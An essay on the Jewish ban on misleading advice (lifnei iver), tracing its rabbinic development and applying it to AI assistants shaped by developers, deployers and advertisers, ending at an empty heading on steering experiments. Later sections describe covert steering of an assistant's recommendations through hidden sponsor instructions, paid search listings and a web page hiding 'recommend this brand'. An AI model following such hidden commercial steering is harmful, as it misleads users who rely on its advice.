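# The Jewish ban on misleading advice and on enabling wrongdoing (lifnei iver), applied to AI assistants

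## The verse and how the rabbis read it

*Lifnei iver* (Hebrew for "before the blind") is a prohibition in halakha, or Jewish law, on giving people bad advice and enabling them to do wrong. It comes from the second clause of Leviticus 19:14: "You shall not insult the deaf, or place a stumbling block before the blind." The verse ends with a call to fear God. A list of curses in Deuteronomy includes one on the same subject: "Cursed be he who misdirects a blind person on his way" (27:18).

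Observant Jews meet the prohibition in ordinary situations. *You Shall Not Place a Stumbling Block Before the Blind (1)*, a lecture from Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli academy of Talmud study, opens with a list of examples. One is whether a religious soldier may lend his radio to a comrade who does not keep the Sabbath. Another is how a pedestrian should answer a Jewish driver who stops on the Sabbath to ask for directions.

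This law regulates giving advice and helping people act. AI assistants do both on a very large scale, advising people who often cannot check the advice and helping with much of what people ask for. As law, the prohibition addresses Jews, and the rabbis who worked it out had neighbours, brokers and shopkeepers in mind. It is of interest to everyone else because the rabbis argued so closely about when an adviser or helper shares the blame.

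### The kinds of source

The argument runs through several layers of text, each building on the earlier ones. The Mishnah is a collection of laws that rabbis in the land of Israel compiled around 200 CE. The Sifra, from roughly the same period, is a commentary that ties laws to the verses of Leviticus, and the Mekhilta does the same for Exodus. The Tosefta is a companion to the Mishnah that collects further rulings. The Talmud records later rabbis' debates about the Mishnah. It exists in a Palestinian version and a longer Babylonian one, which editors finished in the sixth or seventh century and which later law mostly follows. Medieval authorities, among them Rashi in eleventh-century France and Maimonides in twelfth-century Egypt, wrote commentaries on this material and codes that organized it. Later authorities, from the sixteenth century to the present, reconcile the medieval views and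 apply them to new cases.

### Four readings of "blind" and "stumbling block"

Elchanan Samet's essay *You Shall Not Place a Stumbling Block Before the Blind*, also from Yeshivat Har Etzion, arranges the interpretations by their distance from the plain words. In the most literal one, a blind person is someone who cannot see and a stumbling block is a stone or a beam. The Talmud attributes this reading to the Samaritans, who kept the Torah but rejected the rabbis' interpretation of it. The disagreement had practical consequences. *In Front of a Blind Man*, a collection of the main passages from the online library Sefaria, includes one in which the rabbis ask why anyone may trust a Samaritan's word that a cow has calved before. If the claim is false, a Jew may treat a sacred firstborn as an ordinary animal, and the Samaritans did not think that this verse forbade them to cause another person's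 sin.

A slightly wider reading still treats the obstacle as physical but takes "blind" to mean anyone who does not see it, such as a sighted person walking toward a covered pit. Samet finds this reading in Onkelos, the standard Aramaic translation of the Torah. Onkelos has "one who does not see" in this verse but uses the normal Aramaic word for "blind" elsewhere, including in Deuteronomy 27:18.

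The Sifra reads the verse figuratively. The blind person is someone "blind" in a certain matter, who lacks a piece of knowledge and has turned to someone who has it or claims to. The stumbling block is advice that does not suit him, whether about a marriage, a journey or the sale of a field.

The fourth reading, that nobody may help another person to sin, goes furthest and has produced most of the later legal writing. The Talmud gives two cases in the name of Rabbi Natan. A person may not hand a cup of wine to a nazirite, someone who has vowed not to drink wine, or a limb cut from a living animal to a non-Jew. The second case rests on the Noahide laws, seven laws that rabbinic tradition holds binding on all humanity. They prohibit idolatry, blasphemy, murder, robbery, sexual immorality and eating flesh torn from a live animal, and they require a system of justice.

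Maimonides explains that "blind" can describe even a nazirite who knows the cup holds wine, because the desires of his heart keep him from seeing the right path. This moral blindness has little in common with the ignorance the Sifra describes. Asaf Braun (2023), in *עיונים בדיני לפני עיוור* ("Studies in the Laws of Lifnei Iver"), therefore divides the prohibition into two kinds. In one, the person who stumbles acts in error, like a priest who doesn't know that the law bars him from marrying a particular woman. In the other, he sins deliberately and only needs someone to supply the means. Maimonides still counted both as one commandment, and cited the verse as an example of a single prohibition that contains several others.

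### What happened to the literal reading

Most authorities do not think that Leviticus 19:14 prohibits putting a stone in front of a blind person, though none of them permits the act. Maimonides deals with physical dangers under a different verse, Deuteronomy 22:8, which requires the owner of a house to build a parapet around his roof. From it he derives Negative Commandment 298, against leaving hazards in one's land or home. His *Laws of the Murderer and the Preservation of Life* requires the owner of a well or pit to cover it or fence it to a height of ten handbreadths. This leaves Negative Commandment 299 to cover misleading advice and help with sin. Maimonides adds that misleading advice is the simple meaning of Leviticus 19:14.

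OU Torah's *Parshat Acharei Mot/Kedoshim 3*, a commentary from the Orthodox Union, suggests an explanation for this remark, which is that "blind" may have been an idiom for "ignorant". If so, the verse's plain meaning was figurative. The evidence is another Aramaic translation, traditionally ascribed to Jonathan ben Uziel, which keeps the blind man in Leviticus but in Deuteronomy changes him to a traveller who is figuratively blind.

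Other commentators looked for a reason in the verse itself. Elijah Mizrachi noted that nobody limits the ban on cursing to deaf people, so "blind" should be just as broad. The Maharal of Prague pointed to the closing words about fearing God, which the Torah attaches to wrongs that other people cannot detect. Bad advice fits that description because only God knows whether the adviser meant well, whereas an onlooker can see a man set down a stone. A third argument is that the verse says "give" where one would expect "place". Malbim, in *Malbim on Leviticus*, develops it most carefully. He argues that a person who is "given" something knows he is receiving it, whereas the Bible uses "place" for traps that the victim knows nothing about. Advice fits "give" because the recipient takes it knowingly and only the harm in it is hidden.

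None of these arguments settles the matter. Mizrachi's argument supports the covered pit as well as it supports bad advice. Samet answers the Maharal that anyone cruel enough to trip a blind man would do it when nobody was looking, so the reminder about God is apt. The early-twentieth-century scholar Yerucham Perlow pointed out that biblical Hebrew often uses "give" for "place", particularly when the next word is "before".

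Samet's own explanation is that the Torah legislates against wrongs that people have understandable motives to commit, like theft or revenge, and that tripping the blind is mere sadism, beneath the audience the Torah addresses. He adds that the Hebrew word for "stumbling block" is a metaphor all fourteen times it appears in the Bible. His point about vocabulary is good, but his point about motive explains what the rabbis assumed better than it explains what the verse first meant. Alyssa Gray, a historian of rabbinic law, thinks the biblical legislators probably did mean it literally. Her *The Sin of Enabling Another's Sin* (2010) repeats another scholar's observation that Egyptian wisdom literature warned people not to laugh at a blind man or tease a dwarf, so ancient moralists evidently thought their readers needed to be told not to do such things.

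A minority kept the literal reading alongside the others. Meir Simcha of Dvinsk, in his *Meshekh Hokhmah*, and Baruch Epstein, in his *Torah Temimah*, held that the prohibition covers all four readings. Epstein reasoned that the rabbis often add a meaning to a verse but very rarely cancel the literal one. The practical difference is small and concerns punishment. Courts imposed lashes only for prohibitions that a person breaks by a concrete action, and speech or indirect help did not qualify. Joseph Babad, in his *Minchat Chinukh*, noticed that Maimonides leaves *lifnei iver* off his list of offences that carry lashes. Because putting down a stone is plainly an action, Babad inferred that Maimonides did not think the verse covered it. Babad had reservations about this proof, and Epstein concluded instead that someone who trips a blind man breaks this commandment and receives lashes.

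The figurative readings also raise a moral worry. Rabbi Shai Held, quoted in a Sefaria source sheet, grants that the wide interpretation is noble in a way, but he fears that it hides the verse's main concern, protecting people who are powerless and easy to exploit.

### How the prohibition grew

Gray argues that the reading about helping sinners, one of the four, developed in stages over some three hundred years and that its best-known form came late.

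Non-literal readings of the verse are older than the rabbinic texts. Josephus, the first-century Jewish historian, took the law to mean that people must show the road to anyone who doesn't know it, and must not mislead him for a laugh. The early rabbis gave the verse two uses. One was the Sifra's rule about advice. The other appears in the Mishnah and the Mekhilta, and concerns loans at interest, which the Torah forbids between Jews. The mishnah, which Sefaria's *לפני עור* prints in full, lists those who break the law when such a loan goes through: the lender, the borrower, the guarantor and the witnesses. The sages add the scribe who writes the document. The mishnah names five prohibitions, including "before the blind". According to Gray, this is because each participant makes the deal possible for the rest. A lender needs a borrower, and he will not part with his money without witnesses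 and a guarantor. So each participant answers both for his own part and for the sin he has made possible for the others.

The same early rabbis had two more rules about helping with wrongdoing, but attached neither to the verse. "Do not strengthen the hands of transgressors" comes from a mishnah about neighbours. A woman who keeps the purity laws strictly may lend a sieve to a laxer neighbour, and may sort, grind and sift with her, but must stop once water touches the flour, because wet dough can become impure and the neighbour will almost certainly make it so. The other rule, "do not feed a person what is forbidden to him", comes from the Tosefta, which gives the examples of wine for a nazirite and a limb from a living animal.

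Gray says the simplest explanation for why nobody quoted Leviticus in those cases is that the verse applied only to loans. She is more interested in the possibility that it applied only where everyone involved lived under the same norms. All the parties to a loan must avoid interest, whereas a nazirite's vow binds only him and a non-Jew has his own law. The case of the two neighbours fits this explanation less well, since in theory they had the same duties, and Gray has to argue that the rabbis expected different conduct from each. She rejects the idea that the verse covered prohibitions from the Torah and the other rules covered those the rabbis enacted, because the bans on the nazirite's wine and on the limb both counted as Torah law.

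The change came in Babylonia, whose Talmud cites the verse in thirteen places. The Palestinian Talmud does not apply it at all. In the third century Rav still used the verse for loans, saying that whoever lends money without witnesses tempts the borrower to deny the debt. In the fourth century Abaye used it to explain why Jews mark graves, since a priest, who must keep away from the dead, might otherwise walk over one. Most Jews have no such duty, but they must not cause someone who does to break it. Abaye is also the first rabbi recorded as applying the verse to non-Jews, in a case about selling frankincense to idolaters. Rav Papa also applied it to non-Jews a generation later. Then Ravina challenged Rav Ashi for selling a forest to what was presumably a Zoroastrian fire temple, and Rav Ashi defended the sale without disputing that the verse protects non-Jews too.

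Gray argues that the Talmud's editors read this new idea back into the older text. The Tosefta derives the ban on handing over the wine and the limb from "do not feed", while the Babylonian version attributes the ruling to Rabbi Natan and derives it from "before the blind". The editors also limited it to a recipient who could not reach the forbidden thing alone, as when it lies across a river. They may instead have inherited a different version, since Rabbi Natan was a real and much earlier sage from a school friendly to non-Jews. Gray thinks this unlikely, because there is no trace of it in any Palestinian work or in the sayings of any Babylonian rabbi before Abaye. That is an argument from silence, and her dates also depend on the Talmud attributing its sayings correctly, which she admits is open to some doubt. Still, the sayings of three generations of named rabbis fit her account. Later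 halakha takes the Babylonian text as it stands, so the legal result is the same whether or not she is right.

Gray weighs two theories of why the Babylonian rabbis cared and accepts neither on its own. Yaakov Elman attributes their concern to the cosmopolitan town of Mahoza, where rabbis took a serious interest in what non-Jews owed to God. But living in a mixed town could just as well have made the rabbis focus on their own community. Richard Kalmin's work suggests that the reason was fear of idolatry, which fits the cases of the frankincense and the fire temple but not Rav Papa's case, which was about castrating animals.

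The rule about "strengthening" also changed. Its wording left open whether speech alone could break it. In a story in the Babylonian Talmud, a traveller murders his companion in front of the sage Ulla and asks whether he did right. Ulla says yes, and afterwards asks Rabbi Yohanan whether his answer had strengthened a transgressor's hands. Rabbi Yohanan clears him because he had spoken in fear for his life, so the story doesn't settle whether speech alone breaks the rule. Elsewhere the Babylonian rabbis worded the rule as "it is forbidden to assist transgressors", and Gray reads this as narrowing the rule to deeds. The later legal term *mesayea*, "assisting", comes from this wording.

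### Who stands behind an AI assistant's answer

In nearly all of these cases, a particular person gives the advice or offers the cup. At least two businesses, or one business in two roles, contribute to an AI assistant's answer. The developer trains the model, which shapes what it tends to recommend, what it refuses and how readily it agrees with people. The deployer offers the model to users in a product, as a bank does when it puts another company's model into its customer chat. The deployer usually writes standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, and may connect the model to its own documents or catalogue. Some developers also sell an assistant directly to the public and fill both roles.

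The user, who asks the question and decides what to do with the answer, can be "blind" in either of Braun's senses. A customer who asks a bank's assistant which loan to take lacks knowledge, and he usually cannot read the bank's instructions to the assistant. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a fraud knows what he is doing and lacks only the means.

The model itself is unlikely to be the guilty party, since halakha's commandments apply to people. That leaves the people at the two companies, who chose the training and the instructions long before the conversation and will probably never read it. The mishnah about the loan is the closest early precedent for spreading responsibility this widely, because it includes the scribe, who neither lends nor borrows. By analogy, it could apply to a deployer or even a developer. But the scribe can see the terms of the loan as he writes, whereas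 a developer rarely knows what any one user is about to do.

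## Bad advice as a stumbling block

The Sifra's comment on bad advice, available on Sefaria as *Sifra, Kedoshim, Section 2*, gives three examples. In the first, someone asks whether a certain man's daughter may marry a priest and is wrongly told that she may. In the second, an adviser tells a traveller to leave early in the morning, when robbers will attack him, or at noon, when he will suffer from the heat. In the third, an adviser says "sell your field and buy a donkey" and then gets the field for himself.

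Only the third example includes a motive, but Samet, in his essay for Yeshivat Har Etzion, suggests one for each of the others. The man who vouches for the woman is probably thinking of her, since she would lose a husband if the priest knew the truth. Samet calls this concern laudable but says that it doesn't justify misleading the priest. Nobody gains anything when the traveller meets robbers, so Samet concludes that the adviser enjoys watching other people fail.

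That conclusion is awkward for Samet, who defended the figurative reading of the verse by arguing that the Torah has no need to forbid pure sadism. One of the rabbis' own examples involves a sadist. In Sefaria's translation, the adviser speaks "so that robbers should assault them", which means he intends the harm and isn't merely careless. Whatever his reasons, the example implies that an adviser can break the prohibition without gaining anything.

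In the example about the woman, the adviser answers a factual question falsely, whereas the traveller and the landowner receive recommendations. The prohibition therefore covers false statements of fact that someone is going to act on, as well as advice in the usual sense.

### Why the verse ends with the fear of God

The Sifra expects the adviser to defend himself by insisting that he gave good advice. It replies that the matter is "given over to the heart", which is why the verse goes on to say "you shall fear your God". Rashi's commentary, which Sefaria's *Lifnei Iver* prints beside the verse, already makes the Maharal's point that only God knows whether an adviser meant well. Rashi adds that the adviser can therefore always escape blame by saying he meant it for the best.

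The excuse is hard to refute because most bad advice would be good advice for somebody. Many travellers are right to leave early to avoid the heat, and some farmers need a donkey more than another field. If things go badly, the adviser can blame bad luck.

Rashi also reads the curse in Deuteronomy on misdirecting a blind person as a curse on bad advice. In a note that Sefaria prints with Rashi's comment, Avigdor Bonchek suggests that he does so because the surrounding curses deal with sins committed in secret. The intention behind advice is secret, whereas sending a blind man the wrong way on an open road is a public act.

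Before the Sifra, Ben Sira, a Jewish wisdom writer of the second century BCE, had put the burden on the person receiving advice. He warns his readers to find out a counsellor's interest before listening to him. The passage, in Biblia's *Sirach 37:7–15*, also lists people one shouldn't consult, including a merchant about business and a buyer about selling. A landowner who followed this advice would have kept his field. But the warning only helps people who can discover what the counsellor wants, while the Sifra's rule also protects those who can't.

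### What an adviser owes

Maimonides turns the prohibition into a positive duty. In his *Laws of the Murderer* (12:14), at the end of a passage about selling weapons to robbers, he rules that anyone who comes to you for advice must get advice that suits him. The Hebrew, which Sefaria's *Parashat Kedoshim* quotes, is *hogenet lo*, "fitting for him". The adviser therefore has to consider this particular person's needs as well as avoid lying.

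Suppose Reuven asks you whether to offer Shimon a job, and Shimon asks you whether to take it. Fuerst (2024), a rabbinical judge, says in *Advice Column* that you must tell each of them what is right for him, even if that means telling one yes and the other no. He also cites Moshe Feinstein, a leading twentieth-century authority, on a student who asks the head of his academy whether to move to a different one. The head must advise what is best for the student, even if his own academy would lose out.

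The duty extends only to what the adviser honestly believes. The *Sefer HaChinukh*, an anonymous thirteenth-century work on the commandments, describes it as guiding people with "that which we believe to be right and good advice" (as translated in *Mitzvah 232*), and Maimonides uses similar wording in his *Book of Commandments*. Neither says outright that an honest mistake is no breach, but their wording implies it. This also fits the *Chinukh*'s reason for the law, that civilized life depends on people guiding one another well, since few people would give advice if every error were a sin. All Daf's *232. Ha Ha!*, a modern commentary on this passage, similarly holds that people who rely on us can't expect perfect advice, but can expect us not to mislead them for reasons of our own.

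### Testing the conditions

Four elements of the offence recur in these authorities: the person cannot judge the matter himself, the advice does not suit him, the adviser knows this, and the adviser is hiding an interest. None of the authorities lists the elements as a modern statute would.

Someone "blind in a certain matter" can know a great deal about everything else, so a surgeon can be blind about pensions. Tamari, in *Misleading Advice in Judaism*, writes that a client may be blind either to the final effects of the advice or to the adviser's special interest in it. The landowner in the Sifra is a good example of the second kind. He presumably knows his own field better than anyone, and he may know about donkeys too, but he can't see that his adviser wants to buy the field.

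Lister (2006), in *Simplicity, the blind borrower and neuroeconomics*, also counts people who are gullible or easily tempted as blind. He relies on the commandment's traditional heading, which refers to making a *tam*, an innocent or simple person, stumble on the way. Such a person might have all the relevant facts and still be easy to lead astray.

The Sifra and Maimonides both describe a person who comes looking for advice. In *Ethics at Work*, Levine (2005), an economist and rabbi, applies *lifnei iver* to a sale in which the customers don't ask for advice. In his story, a newly married couple with very little money comes into a furniture shop, and the owner, who knows them, shows them his most expensive dining set, at $10,000. The wife timidly asks whether he has anything cheaper. He says he does, but that this set puts the others to shame and he wouldn't skimp on furniture. Levine rules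 that the owner has broken *lifnei iver* because he talked the couple out of a cheaper set and shamed them into buying the expensive one.

Levine then changes the story so that the couple ask for the $10,000 set at once and order it without wanting to see another. The owner then has no duty to say anything, because they haven't asked for his advice. Levine thinks it would even be wrong for him to remark that something cheaper would suit their budget, because that would intrude on their privacy and, for all he knows, a wealthy grandmother is paying.

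The first version of the story also shows that advice can violate the ban even when the adviser has no hidden interest. Everyone knows that a furniture seller wants to sell furniture, yet Levine still finds the owner guilty. The traveller's adviser in the Sifra had no interest to hide, unless wanting the traveller robbed counts as one.

The sources differ on how unsuitable advice must be to count as bad. In the Sifra, bad advice leads to serious harm, such as a forbidden marriage or a robbery. Fuerst is much stricter. He says that an insurance agent must recommend the policy that benefits the client most, rather than the one that pays the agent most. By that standard, recommending an adequate policy is bad advice if the agent has a better one to offer. Maimonides' phrase "fitting for him" could support either standard, and none of these writers discusses a case in which one option is only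 slightly better. The *Chinukh*'s test of honest belief helps with such cases, because an agent who recommends one policy for the commission while thinking another is better isn't giving the advice he believes to be right.

### Sound advice with a hidden interest

Suppose the adviser wants the field but also sincerely thinks that the landowner should sell it and buy a donkey. Several modern writers would still condemn him. Friedman (2002), in *Placing a Stumbling Block Before the Blind Person*, says that the adviser in the Sifra's example broke the law by concealing his motive. An advice columnist on the Jewish website Aish takes the same view of an estate agent who sends his customers to a lawyer friend. The columnist says that people may have a conflict of interest, and may even take money for a recommendation, but may not pose as objective advisers while hoping to bring about a sale. No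 fee changes hands here and the lawyer may be excellent, but the columnist still sees a problem because the agent partly wants to give his friend business.

Moshe Chaim Luzzatto, the eighteenth-century moralist, was stricter still. Weinbach (2003), in *Advice Without Vice*, quotes him in reply to a man who hopes to buy a property and whose acquaintance, a rival buyer, has asked for his opinion of it. The man would lose the property by encouraging his acquaintance to buy it, so he is tempted to find fault with it. In Luzzatto's view, an adviser must recommend what he would do in the asker's place, without any ulterior motive. If good advice would harm the adviser's own interests, he should try to reveal this, and if he can't, he should decline to advise.

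The medieval definitions are less demanding. Maimonides and the *Chinukh* ask whether the advice suits the person and whether the adviser believes in it, and a sincere adviser meets both tests even if he also stands to gain. The Sifra could support either view. When the adviser protests that his advice was good, the Sifra responds by referring to what was in his heart, without disputing the quality of the advice. This could mean that a selfish motive spoils even good advice. Rashi seems to have understood it differently. In his version, the adviser's excuse is that he *meant* well, and God knows whether this is true, so an adviser who did mean well has a sound defence.

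The Sifra, Maimonides and the *Chinukh* don't discuss a sincere adviser with a stake in the outcome, so the older legal texts leave the point open. The narrower view seems better founded in law, because the stricter one rests on modern writers and on Luzzatto, whose book is a guide to piety rather than a legal code. Still, the stricter view has much to recommend it as a rule of conduct, since people with something to gain are poor judges of their own sincerity. Weinbach remarks on how tempting it is to rationalize bad advice as good.

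Concealment may also break the law of *genevat da'at* (literally "stealing the mind"), which bans creating a false impression. This law can apply even when the deceived person loses nothing, whereas *lifnei iver* concerns advice that works against him.

### What disclosure can cure

The Aish column suggests an easy remedy for the estate agent, which is to tell customers that he has a friend who is very experienced with such contracts and offer the friend's number. This discloses the friendship and doesn't pressure customers to leave a lawyer they already use. Disclosure is enough here because the referral was sound and the agent had hidden only his interest in it.

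Luzzatto says that an adviser may never propose something that won't benefit the asker, and he makes no exception for advisers who have declared their interest. Sefaria's lesson *Parashat Kedoshim* gives the example of someone still learning a game who asks his opponent whether to make a certain move. The opponent says yes because the move will help him win. The learner knows that his opponent wants to win, but the lesson still presents the opponent's answer as the kind of advice the verse forbids.

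Disclosure can, however, change a speaker's role. Another Aish column, about advertisements that look like newspaper articles, notes that negotiators routinely tell the other side that a deal is in its interest. Advertisers may likewise list only a product's advantages, if they aren't dishonest or misleading. The reader of an honest advertisement knows he is hearing from a seller and hasn't asked for advice. If he does ask for advice, as the learner did, the seller takes on an adviser's duty.

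Disclosing a commission tells a client about the adviser's interest, but he is still blind to the effects of the advice unless he also has facts about the product itself. Tamari suggests, for example, that lenders could protect borrowers by disclosing the full cost of buying on credit. But he sees a problem specific to Jewish law, because a sale on credit at a stated rate of interest may itself break a rabbinic rule against disguised interest.

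The information also has to be usable. Jewish law requires someone selling an animal to reveal its hidden flaws. Levine told *Time*, in remarks reproduced by the blog Hirhurim (2008), that the seller must disclose them in a way that lets an average person decide whether to buy. A line buried in small print would presumably fail that test. Even clear disclosures may not change what people do. The Aish column on advertising mentions studies in which making advertisements look like articles made them more credible, even to readers who knew they were advertisements.

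### Silence and carelessness

Friedman extends the prohibition furthest when he applies it to people who keep quiet about wrongs in their own organizations. He quotes Nehama Leibowitz, a well-known Bible teacher, who held that a person who stays at home and never protests against the evil around him has broken this commandment. She compares this to the rule about marking graves, where someone who leaves a danger unmarked is responsible for the harm that follows.

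This is hard to extend into a general duty to volunteer advice, and Levine plainly doesn't think one exists. He imagines a developer who wants to build a theme park in Seattle and buys the land through little-known subsidiaries so that the price won't jump. The developer doesn't have to reveal the plan, and he may refuse to answer if an owner asks him directly, but if he answers he must be open and forthright. Levine argues that people would stop investing in information if they had to share all of it. He makes an exception for defects, which a seller must point out unless they are obvious.

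Levine and Leibowitz are partly discussing different things, since Levine has commercial information in mind and Leibowitz has violence and injustice. A separate commandment, Leviticus 19:16, forbids standing by when a neighbour's life is in danger. It can require a person to speak up unasked, whereas *lifnei iver* mainly governs what a person says when giving advice.

Leaving something out of an answer differs from declining to answer. None of these writers discusses the distinction at length, but it follows from Maimonides' rule. An adviser who recommends a house without mentioning that the cellar floods has given advice that does not suit the buyer, even if every word of it is true.

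Modern writers disagree about careless advice. Friedman says that accountants who are not careful with financial statements are guilty of *lifnei iver*, because investors have a right to rely on them. Tamari says that the prohibition is not about advice that merely ends in a loss. The *Chinukh*'s wording supports Tamari, and Friedman cites no legal text for his claim. A middle case is the adviser who knows he hasn't checked but talks as though he had. He can hardly say that he believed in his advice.

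Halakha deals with careless advisers mainly by holding them financially liable. Fuerst gives the standard example of a coin expert who takes a fee to examine a coin and wrongly declares it genuine. The expert must compensate the customer for the loss, even though the mistake was honest. The same applies to lawyers and accountants.

Yeshiva.co's *Culpability for Bad Financial Advice* discusses a harder case, in which homeowners put money into a project called Heftzibah on their rabbis' advice. An expert must pay for a mistake if he took a fee. A novice may have to pay even if he advised for free, and most rabbis are novices in finance. According to the Shach, a seventeenth-century commentator, the Maharam held that a novice is liable only if the client made it clear that he was relying on the advice, but that an expert can be liable without this because he ought to realize that people rely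 on him. The Shach found this puzzling, because the law is otherwise easier on experts than on novices. The *Arukh HaShulchan*, a nineteenth-century code, requires an adviser who helped promote a project to pay even if nobody told him they were relying on him.

Torah in Motion's *Suing for Bad Advice* concludes from this area of law that anyone who is not both well qualified and impartial does best to keep quiet.

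### A broker and his commission

A client asks his broker where to put $100,000 of retirement savings for twenty years. Two funds hold almost the same shares. One charges 1.5% a year and pays the broker a commission, while the other charges 0.2% and pays him nothing. If the shares earn 5% a year before charges, the client ends up with about $199,000 in the first fund and about $255,000 in the second. The broker knows all this, but he recommends the first fund and doesn't mention the commission.

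All four conditions hold. The client is blind in both of Tamari's senses, because he doesn't see what the charges will do to his savings and doesn't know that the broker has a stake. The advice costs him some $56,000 and gets him nothing in return. The broker knows that the advice doesn't suit the client, and he hides his own interest in it. Friedman says that salespeople and consultants break *lifnei iver* if a customer asks their advice and they recommend whatever pays the highest commission, and that stockbrokers break it if they recommend risky securities for the same reason. The broker could claim that he admired the first fund's managers, and nobody could prove otherwise. The Sifra addresses this kind of excuse.

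If the client is a retired fund manager who understands charges, he is blind only to the commission, but on Tamari's account that is enough for the ban to apply. If the client simply orders the expensive fund without asking for an opinion, he is like the couple who ordered the $10,000 dining set, and by Levine's reasoning the broker may fill the order without comment. State law might still require the broker to check that the fund is suitable, and Levine notes that halakha obliges Jews to follow the law of the land.

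Suppose the broker reveals the commission but still recommends the expensive fund. The client can treat the advice with more suspicion, but the advice suits him no better, so the broker still fails Maimonides' test. The broker's conduct would be easier to defend if he made it clear that he was selling one company's funds and not advising anybody. Then he could praise the funds as any advertiser does, as long as he said nothing misleading.

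Suppose instead that the cheaper fund is the one that pays the commission, and that the broker would recommend it to his own brother. The advice is sound and he believes in it. If he doesn't mention the commission, he falls short of the standard in Friedman and the Aish column, but he doesn't clearly break Maimonides' rule. Mentioning it would remove the doubt.

The hardest case is a broker who honestly but wrongly believes that the expensive fund will earn back its charges. He hasn't broken *lifnei iver* as the *Chinukh* describes it, though as a paid expert he may owe the client compensation. But he may believe in the fund because it pays him. Tamari once spoke to an insurance broker whose commission varied from policy to policy, and who began to suspect that his recommendations followed his earnings more closely than his clients' needs. So he entered each client's details into a computer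 and let it choose the policy. In Tamari's view, this kept him clear of the prohibition. That works only if the commissions don't influence the computer's choice.

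## AI advice shaped by advertisers and developers

Tamari's insurance broker let a computer choose his clients' policies because the computer earned no commission. Someone who asks an AI assistant which policy to buy may trust it for much the same reason. But companies can have a stake in what an assistant recommends, which can affect its answer or what appears next to it.

### How an outside interest gets in

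A labelled advertisement is the easiest case to see. The model answers the question, a separate system picks an ad that fits the conversation, and the app shows the ad near the answer. If the two systems really are separate, buying an ad doesn't change the answer.

A sponsor can influence the answer itself through the deployer's standing instructions, often called the system prompt, which users normally can't see. A travel company could use them to instruct the model to favour a hotel chain that pays the company. The model would then recommend the chain in the same helpful tone it uses for everything else.

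Sellers can also pay for a place in the material the model reads. Many assistants search the web or a shop's catalogue before they answer a question about products. If sellers paid for the top results, the model may build its answer from them and never reach a better product further down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives such material no authority, so a model should by default ignore any commands in it. That helps against a web page with "recommend this brand" hidden in the text, but not against a paid listing, which influences the answer without containing a command.

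A developer's own interests can influence a model's advice through training, which works partly by rewarding the answers the developer prefers. If those answers tend to mention the developer's products, the model learns to mention them too, without any written instruction that someone could later discover. The bias might not be deliberate. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, admits in *Claude is a space to think* that it is still learning how models turn the goals it sets into behaviour, and warns that an advertising-based system could therefore have unpredictable results.

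*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) uses the term "probability placement" for undisclosed steering of a model's answer as it is being generated. A model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and a sponsor's influence shifts those probabilities. Ordinary sponsorship rules depend on having an identifiable ad to label, but here the paid part and the rest of the answer form a single piece of prose.

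### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* describes reports from December 2025 that the company's models could put sponsored content first in their answers. A month later, OpenAI announced its advertising plans and ruled this out. It promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and would always be separate and clearly labelled.

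ChatGPT's ads began as an American test on 9 February 2026. By late October they had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. When the test began, OpenAI excluded users under 18 and kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users could also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

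According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one model selects possible ads based on the conversation, an auction determines placement and price, and a different model writes a neutral introduction for the ad. These models and their code are separate from the system that writes the reply. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the auction also weighs relevance, so advertisers can't win on price alone. If OpenAI's account is right, the ads don't influence ChatGPT's replies, but the public mostly has to take the company's word for this.

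OpenAI is giving businesses more ways to reach its users. In September it began testing sponsored agents, separately labelled chats that represent a brand and answer questions about its products. OpenAI builds them from instructions and product lists that the business supplies. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that some American businesses can also publish such an agent for free. OpenAI also has an assistant called dots, which makes suggestions unasked and can buy things for its user. OpenAI told Digiday that it was concentrating on the unpaid experience before considering ads in dots. *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* points out that this leaves the possibility open.

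The Model Spec deals with the other routes by ranking instructions, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the deployer (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), then the user's. It acknowledges that users may not know about a deployer's instructions and may have different goals. Even so, it gives deployers broad latitude, on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors.

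OpenAI goes further for its own products. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT, and says it aims to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. But the Model Spec only encourages outside deployers to adopt the extra principles that bind ChatGPT. A sponsor's hidden instruction would break OpenAI's promise in ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover another company's product built on the same model, though other rules, including OpenAI's usage policies, might still stop it. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention advertisers or deployers.

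Anthropic made the opposite decision on ads. On 4 February 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT*, 2026), it pledged that Claude would carry no sponsored links or unrequested product placements, and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Anthropic gives the example of someone who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. The company concedes that transparent or opt-in advertising might avoid some of these problems, and says it will explain why if it ever needs to revisit the policy.

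Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that guides the model's training, deployers may restrict and adjust what Claude does but may not turn it against the users it is serving. Claude also should not give Anthropic's interests special weight when it advises people, apart from considering the legal, financial and reputational harm its own conduct could cause the company.

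Ben Sira's advice to ask what a counsellor stands to gain also applies to the companies that make AI assistants. Anthropic advertised its pledge during the Super Bowl with spots mocking assistants that slip sales pitches into advice. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Claude's daily downloads more than tripled between January and mid-February, to about 225,000. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to make the promise and, as long as customers care, to keep it.

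### Experiments on steering and detection

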